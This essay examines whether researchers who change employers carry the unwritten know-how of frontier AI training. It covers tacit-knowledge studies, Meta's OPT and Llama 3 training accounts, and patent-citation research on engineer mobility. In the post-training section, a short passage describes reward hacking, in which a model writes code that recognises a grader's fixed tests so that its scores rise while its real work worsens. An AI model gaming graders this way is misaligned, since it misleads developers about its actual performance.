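# Researcher mobility as a carrier of frontier AI training know-how

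## What training know-how is, and the claim that people carry it

Researcher mobility is the movement of scientists and engineers between employers and between countries. In artificial intelligence, it matters most at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many people in AI policy believe that some of the know-how needed to train a leading model has not been published in papers or code, and that it spreads mainly when the people who have it change jobs. Whether they are right affects how to judge visa rules, employment contracts and staff vetting.

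A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a text fluently but follows instructions badly. To make it useful, developers then do post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. A training run is one execution of any of these processes from start to finish. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks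 or months, so a lab cannot simply repeat one until it succeeds, and its staff have to rely partly on judgment.

### What people know and cannot tell

Codified knowledge is written down in a form that a competent reader can use without the author's help. Tacit know-how is skill and judgment that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

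Polanyi's stock example was the cyclist, who can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a quite wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance (*Tacit Knowing*, 1962). Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still not recognise it at the bedside. Polanyi argued that being able to teach such skills doesn't mean teachers can tell all they know, because instruction always leaves a gap that pupils must bridge by their own effort. A pupil who does so discovers something the teacher could not say. He thought close study could narrow this gap by making some parts of a skill explicit, but never all of them.

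Talk about AI know-how tends to run together three different things:

- what nobody can put into words, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a result looks wrong;
- what nobody has bothered to write down, such as a setting that everyone on the team takes for granted, or a list of the approaches that failed;
- what somebody has written down and the company keeps secret, such as source code or an internal report.

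Know-how is tacit only if it can't be put into words or if nobody has written it down. A secret document is codified knowledge with few readers. Someone who changes jobs may carry all three kinds of knowledge at once, which makes them hard to separate afterwards, but the differences matter in practice. A spy can copy a secret file without hiring anybody, and an afternoon of note-taking can capture an unwritten setting, but neither method works for a skill that resists description. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", a remark that Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* relayed from TechCrunch. He was describing a codified secret, which is very different from the skill of Polanyi's cyclist.

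### The laser that nobody could build from paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence that the tacit part can stop competent people from making progress. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows a group of physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser was a carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, when nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

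In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government establishments and five in university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The first journal article had come out in June 1970, papers citing it were appearing at about thirteen a quarter, and preprints and internal reports also circulated. But nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning, or sending or receiving a person.

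In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the articles had left out. A builder with only the circuit diagram would put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not work. A builder who had been to a successful laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too. The experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

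The failures most relevant to mobility involved go-betweens. Two of Collins's respondents said they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that acted as a source had a working laser. This suggests that a recruiter who wants this kind of knowledge needs someone who has done the work, rather than a well-briefed colleague.

The study gives much weaker support to the idea that people must change jobs. Of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long stay, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary worker. The other eight happened through visits and calls. Rival AI companies do not usually show each other around, so they may have to hire people to learn what the physicists could learn from a visit. That is an inference about AI, which the laser study did not test.

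The articles also left out some knowledge that could have been written down. Scientists told Collins that they answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that one publishes enough to prove the result but never enough for others to repeat it. Collins called the case untypical of science and probably unusually well suited to his argument, because the field was new and the skill was embodied in visible objects. Reinvention was also possible. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser.

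*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a sharper case that Collins found a generation later. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that vibrating sapphire crystals lose energy extraordinarily slowly. The group measured quality factors, which are higher when energy is lost more slowly, of up to 4 × 10⁸. No one outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then hosted a Moscow physicist in their own laboratory for a week, and still could not reproduce the result. In June 1999, after another week with him in Glasgow, they passed 10⁸. The skill moved a second time when one of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

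What the visitor brought was partly a sense of touch, such as how much grease to leave on the thread that held the crystal. The Russians had already mentioned the grease in a book, but there are no words for the right amount. He also brought patience. The Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a figure after a morning of consistent readings, and they watched him vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed one. The visits also convinced them that the Russian result was real, which kept them going through months of failure. Knowing that something can be done, and roughly how hard it is, helps a good deal when trying to repeat it.

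Collins used such cases to list five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact. Concealed knowledge is what the expert holds back or the journal has no room for. Mismatched salience occurs when the expert does not realise what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge has to be conveyed by pointing or showing. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that the learner picks up without either party noticing that they matter. Uncognizable knowledge is like the grammar of a native language, which people use without knowing how. Much of this is tacit only for a time. Once somebody works out that the length of a lead matters, the next article can give it, and readers no longer need to learn it from a person.

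### Three propositions

The claim that moving researchers are the main carriers of frontier know-how contains three propositions, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Documents leave out something that matters. A competent team with every published paper and every released model would still do worse than the leaders, for want of knowledge.
2. People who move transmit what the documents leave out. The new employer gets better at training models because of what the recruit knows, over and above an extra pair of hands.
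3. This channel carries more than the others do, among them papers, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), copying, theft and plain rediscovery.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a rough measure of whether there is anything to leave out. It examines what predicts the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression splits each score into the effects of training compute (the amount of calculation used), the release period and the developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. The developer accounts for 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on the sample, so developers do seem to differ in something besides compute. At the very top, though, compute explains 80% to 90%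 of performance. The best models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from techniques that the whole field shared.

This is good evidence that company-specific advantages exist, but poor evidence about what they consist of. The developer effect combines data sets, fine-tuning methods and engineering skill, so it can't show whether an advantage comes from a secret file or a gifted team. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After controlling for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. This fits poorly with the idea that a firm owns a stock of know-how and applies it every time.

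The regression has weaknesses too. It takes compute as given, but somebody had to make a run of that size work. If the scarce skill lies in keeping thousands of chips training productively, the regression will attribute its benefits to scale. The data also stop in early 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

### Who believes it, and who doubts it

In economics, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a fairly pure version of the belief in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*. They call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving" and treat the graduate students of leading scientists as the people who bring it into firms. They measure what happens to firms that hire these graduates, but they assume the knowledge is tacit, citing a 2015 source that predates large language models.

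Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has made a similar claim. In an interview quoted in Sun (2025), *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, he argued that secrecy protects an AI company only briefly and that DeepSeek puts its value in its team, whose members "accumulate a lot of know-how". That does not show that any one of them could take the know-how elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published in August 2026, Liang insisted in leaked minutes of an investor meeting that DeepSeek consists of "regular people" and that its advantage is teamwork. He has reasons to play down individual stars, since ChinaTalk describes him as trying hard to keep the company out of political controversy. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* reports that he named access to compute as the main gap between China and the United States at the same meeting.

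Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is often and rightly counted among those who think people carry the crucial knowledge, but the knowledge he has in mind is mostly secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, he warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone with the secrets in their head. He also wrote that many key algorithmic secrets would fit into a short conversation. If so, they would also fit into an email, and a person would be a convenient way to carry them but not a necessary one.

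The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on this the same month, asking whether China wouldn't have to hire Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the early GPT models, if the valuable thing is a researcher's intuition. Aschenbrenner divided the knowledge into layers. The basic approach is quick to communicate, below it are a lot of details that matter, and at the bottom is the engineering that makes big training runs work. He agreed that this engineering was more like tacit knowledge, but he expected China to work it out for itself. He thought China might miss the next big idea in reinforcement learning unless it stole it. When Patel asked why the Chinese labs would manage the engineering and not the idea, Aschenbrenner began by saying "I don't know," then cited the German atomic bomb project, which pursued the wrong approach because Enrico Fermi had kept a measurement on graphite secret.

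Patel suspected that several groups often reach the next step at about the same time because the previous step suggests it. That would weaken the claim that people are the main channel, even if everything Polanyi and Collins wrote is right. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 openly in 2025, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. So a Chinese lab quickly got a working version of the idea. The result alone is not enough to tell how much of that version came from hires, published work, copying or the team's own trial and error.

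## The judgment that goes into a large training run

Training a large model involves a long series of choices, and the published literature settles some of them much better than others. Two of the more candid accounts from inside a big company come from Meta. In 2022 it released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. In 2024 it described how it trained the much stronger Llama 3. Both models are long obsolete, but the steps of a training run are recognisably the same.

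### Choosing the data

The first decision is what data to train the model on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, much of it from the web. Meta's Llama team removed duplicates, filtered out junk with hand-written rules, and trained classifiers to pick out good text. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

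They chose these proportions by training several small models on a candidate mix, using the results to predict how a large model would do on it, and repeating this with other mixes. Then they trained a larger model on the most promising mix and checked it on benchmarks. Any competent team could copy this method, but it would still have to decide which mixes are worth trying, since nobody can try them all.

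Some of the results would have been hard to guess. One filter deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. People who read the deleted lines found menus and cookie warnings, but also a lot of good text. The team kept the filter because the models did better with it. The team also stripped out markdown, the light formatting that marks headings and bold type, because it made models that learn mainly from web pages worse.

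A team can repair a mistake in the data if somebody spots it in time. During the main training run, the Llama team added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reduced some subsets that it had come to consider poor. It didn't explain how it had identified them. One way to find poor data is to read it. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei wrote that he enjoys reading data more than the average researcher does, and that he once spent a few days doing so while collecting a data set.

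An unnoticed mistake can ruin an entire training run. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or about 67 days of uninterrupted work at the speed the team reported, 400 trillion operations a second on each of 16,384 chips. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes the OPT logbook, in which engineers estimated that leaving their roughly 1,000 chips idle cost $2,500 an hour. At the same hourly price per chip, the Llama run would cost about $65 million, and its chips were newer and probably more expensive.

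### What small runs can predict

Labs therefore try out most decisions on small models first. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small runs, that predicts the results of a larger one. Teams often use scaling laws to decide whether to spend a fixed compute budget on training a big model on less text or a smaller one on more. They choose the combination that gives the lowest predicted loss (the model's error in predicting the next token).

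The Llama team trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes, fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best split. They then assumed that the best number of tokens, T, grows as a power of the compute budget, C:

T = A × C^α

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α. The team fitted the law by drawing the best line through the low points. To make a prediction, they extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times their largest test budget, and read off 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters. They then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

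Suppose the slope had been too steep by 0.03, with the line still correct in the middle of the tested range. At the largest test budget, the line would overstate the best number of tokens by 12%, which is easy to miss because each low point is itself an estimate. At full scale, the error would be 43%. On the same budget, the team would have planned to train a model of only about 280 billion parameters on nearly 24 trillion tokens.

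A somewhat wrong split would probably reduce performance only slightly, because the team found that the curves flatten around their lowest point as compute budgets grow. They also used small runs to forecast the big model's score on a science benchmark, and the forecast was only slightly too low. On this question, at least, a written procedure has replaced much of what might otherwise be guesswork.

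The team's answer can't be reproduced from its published numbers. With α at 0.53 and A at 0.29, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion, and training on only 10.5 trillion would imply a model of more than 600 billion parameters. An α of about 0.538 would give the right figure, so the team presumably worked with more digits than it published. One email could supply the missing digits, but a reader who trusted the printed formula would have planned a very different model.

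Untested changes are more dangerous than a slightly wrong slope, because a small test may be too short to reveal the fault. Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, trained its SmolLM3 model on 11 trillion tokens. Its comparison runs mostly used a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens, according to a reader's summary, *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). If a new setting made training fail at random about once every trillion tokens, a 45-billion-token test would have about a 4% chance of revealing the problem, and the full run would hit it about eleven times. The odds may be worse in practice, since some faults appear only in large models.

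Benefits can also disappear at scale. The Llama team added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of training. Their 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Researchers have to judge which small-scale results to trust, and the formula doesn't help them do so.

### Settings, breakdowns and loss spikes

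The learning rate determines how much the model's parameters change at each update, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each one. Too high a learning rate can make training unstable, while too low a rate wastes compute. The Llama team published a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for its largest model and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for its smallest. It started with a batch size of 4 million tokens for stability, then doubled it twice during training for efficiency.

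Another team can start from these numbers, but it can't be sure that they suit its own model, data and chips. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, described the difficulty at a workshop in December 2022, according to unofficial minutes (Teague, 2022, *Has It Trained Yet?*). Her team could run experiments on a 62-billion-parameter version, but these didn't settle how to adapt the learning rate to a model almost nine times as large.

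The chips then have to keep working, and because they run in step, one failure can stop the entire job. In 54 days of the Llama run there were 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, processor memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Some faults are harder to detect than a crash. A chip that still works, but slowly, can hold up thousands of others, and the problem can look like a slow network connection.

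Despite all this, the Llama team needed significant manual work only three times. Software handled the rest, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. By contrast, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that their run on 992 older chips needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures, plus an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Glenn Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculated that the job was up only 52% to 59% of the time.

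On those figures, the later team would get at least 50% more training out of the same number of chips. Part of that difference comes from skill, but by then much of that skill had been built into software. An engineer at another company who lacks Meta's monitoring and recovery tools is missing code rather than skill. Teams without such tools do more by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of open models on a brand-new cluster, where the team had to submit a new job every time an error stopped the run. It also notes that ordinary scheduling software could automate much of this work.

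Loss spikes call for more judgment. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a spike as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery for some time. The engineers can wait, or they can go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and lose the progress made since. If they go back, they usually need to change something too. Chowdhery's team restarted from before the spike and skipped a few batches of data. Zhang and colleagues restarted with a lower learning rate from an earlier checkpoint, which they chose using two internal measurements that tended to go wrong just as the loss did. They also tried a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model, but progress soon stalled and they changed back.

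The 114-page OPT logbook is valuable because it records this kind of trial and error. Susan Zhang went through the history at the same workshop. Five engineers had three months and about a thousand chips for a job that needed 33 days of continuous training. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. At $2,500 an hour, a month of chip time comes to about $1.8 million. A bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits a model's calculations across chips, made some of the early tests worthless. The team gave up on run 11, their first attempt at full scale, and moved to run 12. Teague noted that the team had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debating them, and that many of the problems were hard to reproduce on smaller models.

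Some of the trouble recorded in the logbook had an ordinary cause, so the logbook does not prove that large runs depend on a rare skill. The team stored numbers in a 16-bit format called FP16, which can make training unstable, and the minutes describe the failure to use another format, bfloat16, as an oversight. The Llama engineers used bfloat16 and chose a plain design for stability. They reported few loss spikes and no need to intervene to correct divergence. Later teams may have been able to get part of what the OPT engineers learned by changing one configuration setting.

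### Post-training and the problem of grading

After pretraining, the Llama team asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which they would prefer. For each prompt, the language model generated between 10 and 30 answers. The team used the reward model to select the best one, then trained the language model on the selected answers. They repeated the cycle six times. They also trained the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using more complex reinforcement learning, which they thought was less stable and harder to scale.

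That choice dates the account, because reinforcement learning has since become central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. A lab that uses it needs environments (such as a code repository with a bug to fix) in which a model attempts tasks, and graders that score the attempts. Someone has to decide which tasks to include, how hard to make them and what earns a reward. If the grader checks only whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, a model can score well by writing code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. Its scores then rise while its real work gets worse, and the lab may not find out until people use the model.

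Grading was difficult even in Llama's simpler set-up. The team rated the quality of training examples both with the reward model and by asking Llama itself, and the two ratings often disagreed. They kept an example if either rating was high, because this found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test. They also noticed that their training method sometimes made the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. They traced this to the special markers that format a conversation, and left those out of the calculation. Other teams can now copy both fixes, but they still have to notice the next strange behaviour themselves and guess its cause.

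### Changing many things at once

Some labs have too little compute for all this testing. Yi Tay left Google to co-found Reka, a small AI company. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, Tay (2024) explained that researchers at a large company try their ideas on a small model, then test the best ones on successively larger models. Reka had too little compute for him to keep working this way, so he relied instead on "yolo" runs (from "you only live once"), which change many variables at once based on gut feeling. He wrote that Reka needed only a very small number of short test runs to arrive at its 21-billion-parameter model, and he gave much of the credit to intuition that he and his colleagues had built up in earlier jobs.

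This is unusually direct testimony that judgment learned at one employer can save compute at the next, but it comes from a founder describing his own company's success. He wrote that the yolo runs "fortunately turned out well", and founders whose instincts failed them are less likely to write about it. Nobody compared his team with a less experienced one that had the same chips, which would settle the matter.

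The intuition did not help much with hardware. Some clusters that Reka rented failed every few hours, and Tay found it almost impossible to tell beforehand which ones would. Some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. He recalled that someone at Google had accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. He suspected that this was due more to the competence of Google's hardware staff than to its chips.

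Wei explains skill at yolo runs differently. He said one researcher did them more successfully than he did because that researcher had built the codebase. Someone who wrote the code knows what is safe to change. If the skill comes from that knowledge, it should lose much of its value at a company with different code, whereas Tay's sense of which settings work should transfer better. The two explanations are compatible, and neither man offered evidence beyond his own experience.

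### Attempts to write it down

Some practitioners have tried to share more of what they learn in training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) opens with a complaint that research reports show only what worked, and leave out the loss spikes and the debugging at two in the morning. In the abstract for a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, claimed that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Hugging Face has released much more than most companies. Its *SmolLM3* gives the model's architecture, the exact data mixture for each of three pretraining stages, and the method for teaching the model to reason. The company could publish the full mixtures partly because it had used public data sets.

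SmolLM3 is a small model, though. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which took about 0.5% of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. A newcomer can learn a great deal about data and testing from a recipe at that scale, but less about faults that appear only on thousands of chips.

Advice on training models on supercomputers is becoming public too. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models. It offers "do-this-not-that" lessons from runs on the laboratory's machines, and covers failures, checkpointing and automatic restarts. At least some of this engineering can therefore be taught in a lecture, although it is close to what Aschenbrenner thought of as mostly tacit.

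Reading about a problem does not always prevent it. Meta's OPT logbook, published in 2022, recorded a tensor-parallelism bug. Hugging Face's engineers later ran into a tensor-parallelism bug of their own, which Tunstall described as quietly sabotaging a run for days. Engineers can learn from a warning what sort of fault to look for, but they still have to find it in their own code.

Much of what the documents omit is simply secret. The Llama paper gives the share of each broad category of data but not the data itself, and somebody at Meta could easily have supplied a list of sources. Internal software is also secret. In an interview in the *WhyNotTV Ep4 Transcript* (2026), an engineer identified as Jiayi argued that ideas are easy to come by and that the valuable skill is building the infrastructure to test them quickly. The interviewer asked whether Llama had fallen short of GPT because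 its code had too many bugs. "Maybe. I don't know," he answered, adding that he would guess so. This is weak evidence about Meta, but if he is right, the advantage lies in years of small corrections to a codebase, too many for any engineer to remember but all included in a stolen copy of the code.

Most negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of which approaches have failed, could also be put into words but is unwritten or unpublished. The OPT logbook is evidence that a team can record its failed attempts as it goes. Keeping such a record takes time, and a company has little reason to spare its rivals the same mistakes.

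The remaining know-how is judgment that no one has managed to turn into instructions, such as when to give up on a run, which small experiment to distrust, or which five settings to change together. This judgment looks tacit in Polanyi's sense, though the history of loss spikes suggests that parts of it will become explicit. A lab with enough compute for hundreds of test runs can measure much of what Tay had to guess, so an experienced recruit's instincts are probably worth most to a company short of chips.

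## How a new hire passes on know-how, and what it is worth

A researcher who moves to another lab passes on her judgment gradually, through her work, if she passes it on at all. Suppose an engineer who has been through several large training runs joins a lab that has trained only small models. In her second month, the loss on a run jumps and stays high. Her new colleagues suspect bad luck, but she has seen that curve before and recognises a fault. She advises against two of the remedies they are considering because her old team lost weeks on both. She then suggests a learning rate and a checkpoint to restart from, which may be wrong but give the team a default to test.

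A new hire's other effects take longer. She may change what the team accepts as a good result, as the Moscow physicist did for his Glasgow hosts in Collins's sapphire study. She trains colleagues by explaining her work and by letting them watch it. When she is stuck, she can ask people she knows elsewhere.

Most of these steps are well documented in a case from the semiconductor industry. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, used interviews and patent records to study how South Korea and Taiwan caught up in chips. Samsung entered the memory business in 1983 and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it hired experienced Korean engineers from IBM, Intel and other American companies. Some Korean companies paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their own chief executives.

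Within six months, the laboratory had mastered a 64-kilobit memory chip that Samsung had licensed from the American company Micron. Competitors had predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce one. Ten months later, the laboratory had its own design for the next generation, reportedly better than the one Samsung had licensed from Micron. The recruits saved Samsung some trial and error, and the laboratory also trained engineers who had studied in Korea. By 1989, 12 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had both a US graduate degree and experience at a US company. Their share of the key posts later fell as locally trained engineers took over.

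Samsung did much else at the same time, though. Korean chip companies signed 101 technology licences between 1983 and 1988, equipment makers helped them with manufacturing, and Samsung spent 12.6% of its 1987 sales on research and development. The case is good evidence that experienced recruits can speed up the progress of a company that is also investing heavily, but we can't tell from it how much of the catching up was due to the recruits.

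Taiwanese engineers who returned home from the United States kept asking former colleagues there for technical advice. Such contacts can also carry knowledge back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor companies, found that when a company lost staff to another, it became more likely to cite the new employer's patents. A lab that loses a researcher may therefore learn something in return, if the researcher and former colleagues are still free to talk.

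The transfer can fail at any of these steps. If the engineer's skill was knowing which parts of her old codebase were safe to change, as Jason Wei suspected of one colleague, she will have to learn a new codebase before she can contribute much. She may also lack authority. In a team that settles most questions by debate, as the OPT team did, the newest member can lose an argument even when she is right. Samsung put its recruits in charge of development teams, which presumably helped them get their advice adopted.

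A new hire's knowledge may also be out of date. If an engineer had taken the Llama team's wariness of complex reinforcement learning to another lab in 2024, her advice would have become questionable within a year, after DeepSeek released R1.

### What a list of failures is worth

Knowledge of what doesn't work is the easiest part of this know-how to put a price on. In an invented example, a lab has 40 candidate changes to its training recipe, and each test uses 1% of the compute for a full run. A new hire who has already seen 16 of the changes fail can rule them out, so the lab runs 24 tests instead of 40 and saves 16% of a full run's compute. If a full run costs $65 million, the rough estimate given earlier for the largest Llama 3 model, she has saved the lab about $10 million.

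A lab with less compute uses the same compute with the hire as without her, but ends up with a better recipe. Suppose it can run only 24 tests. Without her, it picks 24 of the 40 candidates at random and finds, on average, 4.8 of the 8 useful changes. With her, it tests the right 24 and finds all 8.

The saving is smaller if the new employer already knows some of these things. If its own staff had ruled out 8 of the same 16 changes, the hire would save only 8% of a run. Two labs that work on similar problems have probably ruled out many of the same changes, so a recruit from a close rival may save less than her reputation suggests.

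It also shrinks as recipes change. Suppose that every six months a quarter of the candidates drop off the list, and ideas that the hire has never tested replace them. If the list loses useful and useless ideas at the same rate, the saving is

S = k × c × (1 − d)^n

where k is the number of dead ends she knew when she left her old lab, c is the cost of a test, d is the share of candidates that each change of recipe replaces, and n is the number of changes since she left. With k at 16, c at 1% and d at 25%, she saves 16% of a run if she starts at once, 12% after six months, 9% after a year and about 5% after two years. The real value of d surely varies. A preferred learning rate may be useless as soon as the architecture changes, whereas a habit of distrusting short tests should last much longer.

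Old knowledge can also do harm. An idea may have failed at her previous lab because of a bug, or because the model was too small to benefit from it. Suppose one of the 16 changes she rules out would now cut the compute needed for a full run by 20%. The lab saves 16% of a run's compute once by skipping the tests, but loses 20% on every full run until somebody tries the idea. A sensible lab would retest some of the ideas its recruits dismiss, particularly those with the largest potential payoff, and accept a smaller saving on tests.

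### Hiring as a leak

For the lab that paid for the original tests, this transfer of know-how is a leak. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of knowledge and argued that no law can give an owner full control over knowledge. Using it reveals part of it, and "mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information". In the example, a rival gets the benefit of 16 tests for the price of a salary. That is efficient in one sense, because nobody has to repeat the tests, but it gives the first lab less reason to run them. Employers can anticipate this loss. In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment*, Pakes and Nitzan started from Arrow's remark to work out when a scientist would still leave to join or found a rival.

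Arrow's point was theoretical, and economists trying to measure the leak have mostly used patents, which name their inventors and cite the earlier patents they build on. If an inventor's name appears on one company's patent and later on another's, she has probably moved, and researchers can check whether her new employer began citing her old employer's patents more often after she arrived.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents and found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. Knowledge was more localized where engineers often moved between local companies. This fits Arrow's account, but Silicon Valley differs from other regions in many ways besides how often engineers change jobs.

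Song and colleagues followed individuals instead. They found 28 engineers who had patented for American organisations and then for Korean or Taiwanese ones. After moving, the engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations, 8.39% of which were to their former employers' patents. To estimate how many to expect by chance, the researchers matched each cited patent with an uncited one from the same technology class and about the same date. Only 3.49% of the matched patents belonged to the former employers. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 48 citations rather than 20, or about one extra per engineer. All 82 patents were the engineers' own, so the test can show that they kept using what they knew, but not that anyone at the new company learned it.

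Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, paired 3,976 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed companies with similar patents whose inventors stayed put. They compared how often the hiring companies cited the two groups before and after the move. Hiring companies were already citing their future recruits' patents more often before the move, so comparing the groups only afterwards would have exaggerated the effect of hiring.

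After allowing for that difference, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor increased the company's use of her earlier inventions by about 202%. But the rate started very low, rising from 0.014 citations a year per patent to about 0.04, or from one citation every 71 years to one every 25.

Almost half of the increase in citations came from the recruit citing her own earlier work. Colleagues who had not worked with her accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal expected her own role to fade as others picked up what she knew, but it persisted. A company may therefore benefit from a recruit's knowledge while she stays without her colleagues learning much of it. She can also bargain for a good part of the knowledge's value, because it would leave with her.

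### When hiring helps most

In a companion paper, *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu again used the patents of engineers who left US companies for foreign ones, to study which moves transfer the most knowledge. Transfer was more likely when the new employer relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the company's existing expertise, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core business. Domestic and international moves were about equally effective.

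If the same holds in AI, a lab entering a new area should learn more from a hire than an established lab that adds one more pretraining expert to a large pretraining team. That agrees with the example above, in which overlapping knowledge saves nothing. But the result comes from chip engineers' patents, which are very different from language model training, and it concerns how much knowledge moves, not how valuable it is. A small correction at a frontier lab might be worth more than everything a hire teaches a lab behind the frontier.

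### Why patents are a weak guide

Patent citations are a rough measure of learning, even in the chip industry. Patent examiners add many of them, and applicants add others to avoid litigation. Singh and Agrawal compare a patent citation to a doctoral student's citation of her adviser's paper. She may have learned the idea by reading the paper or by working with him, and the citation looks the same either way, so citations can't be used to separate tacit know-how from what anyone could have read. In large samples, though, they correlate fairly well with real flows of knowledge.

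Patents are a worse measure for AI training, because an application has to disclose the invention, and a lab that wants to keep its training methods secret has good reason not to file one. Negative knowledge doesn't appear in patents at all, since nobody patents the 16 changes they decided not to test. The patent studies could miss most of what a lab gains from a recruit.

Selection biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because companies do not hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected how likely they were to move. A company may also hire an expert because it has already decided to enter her field. It would then have bought equipment, read the literature and cited more of the field's patents even if she had turned the job down. Singh and Agrawal's before-and-after comparison accounts for lasting differences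 between inventors, but it can't rule out a change of strategy that coincides with the hire. They acknowledged that only something close to random assignment of moves would settle the question.

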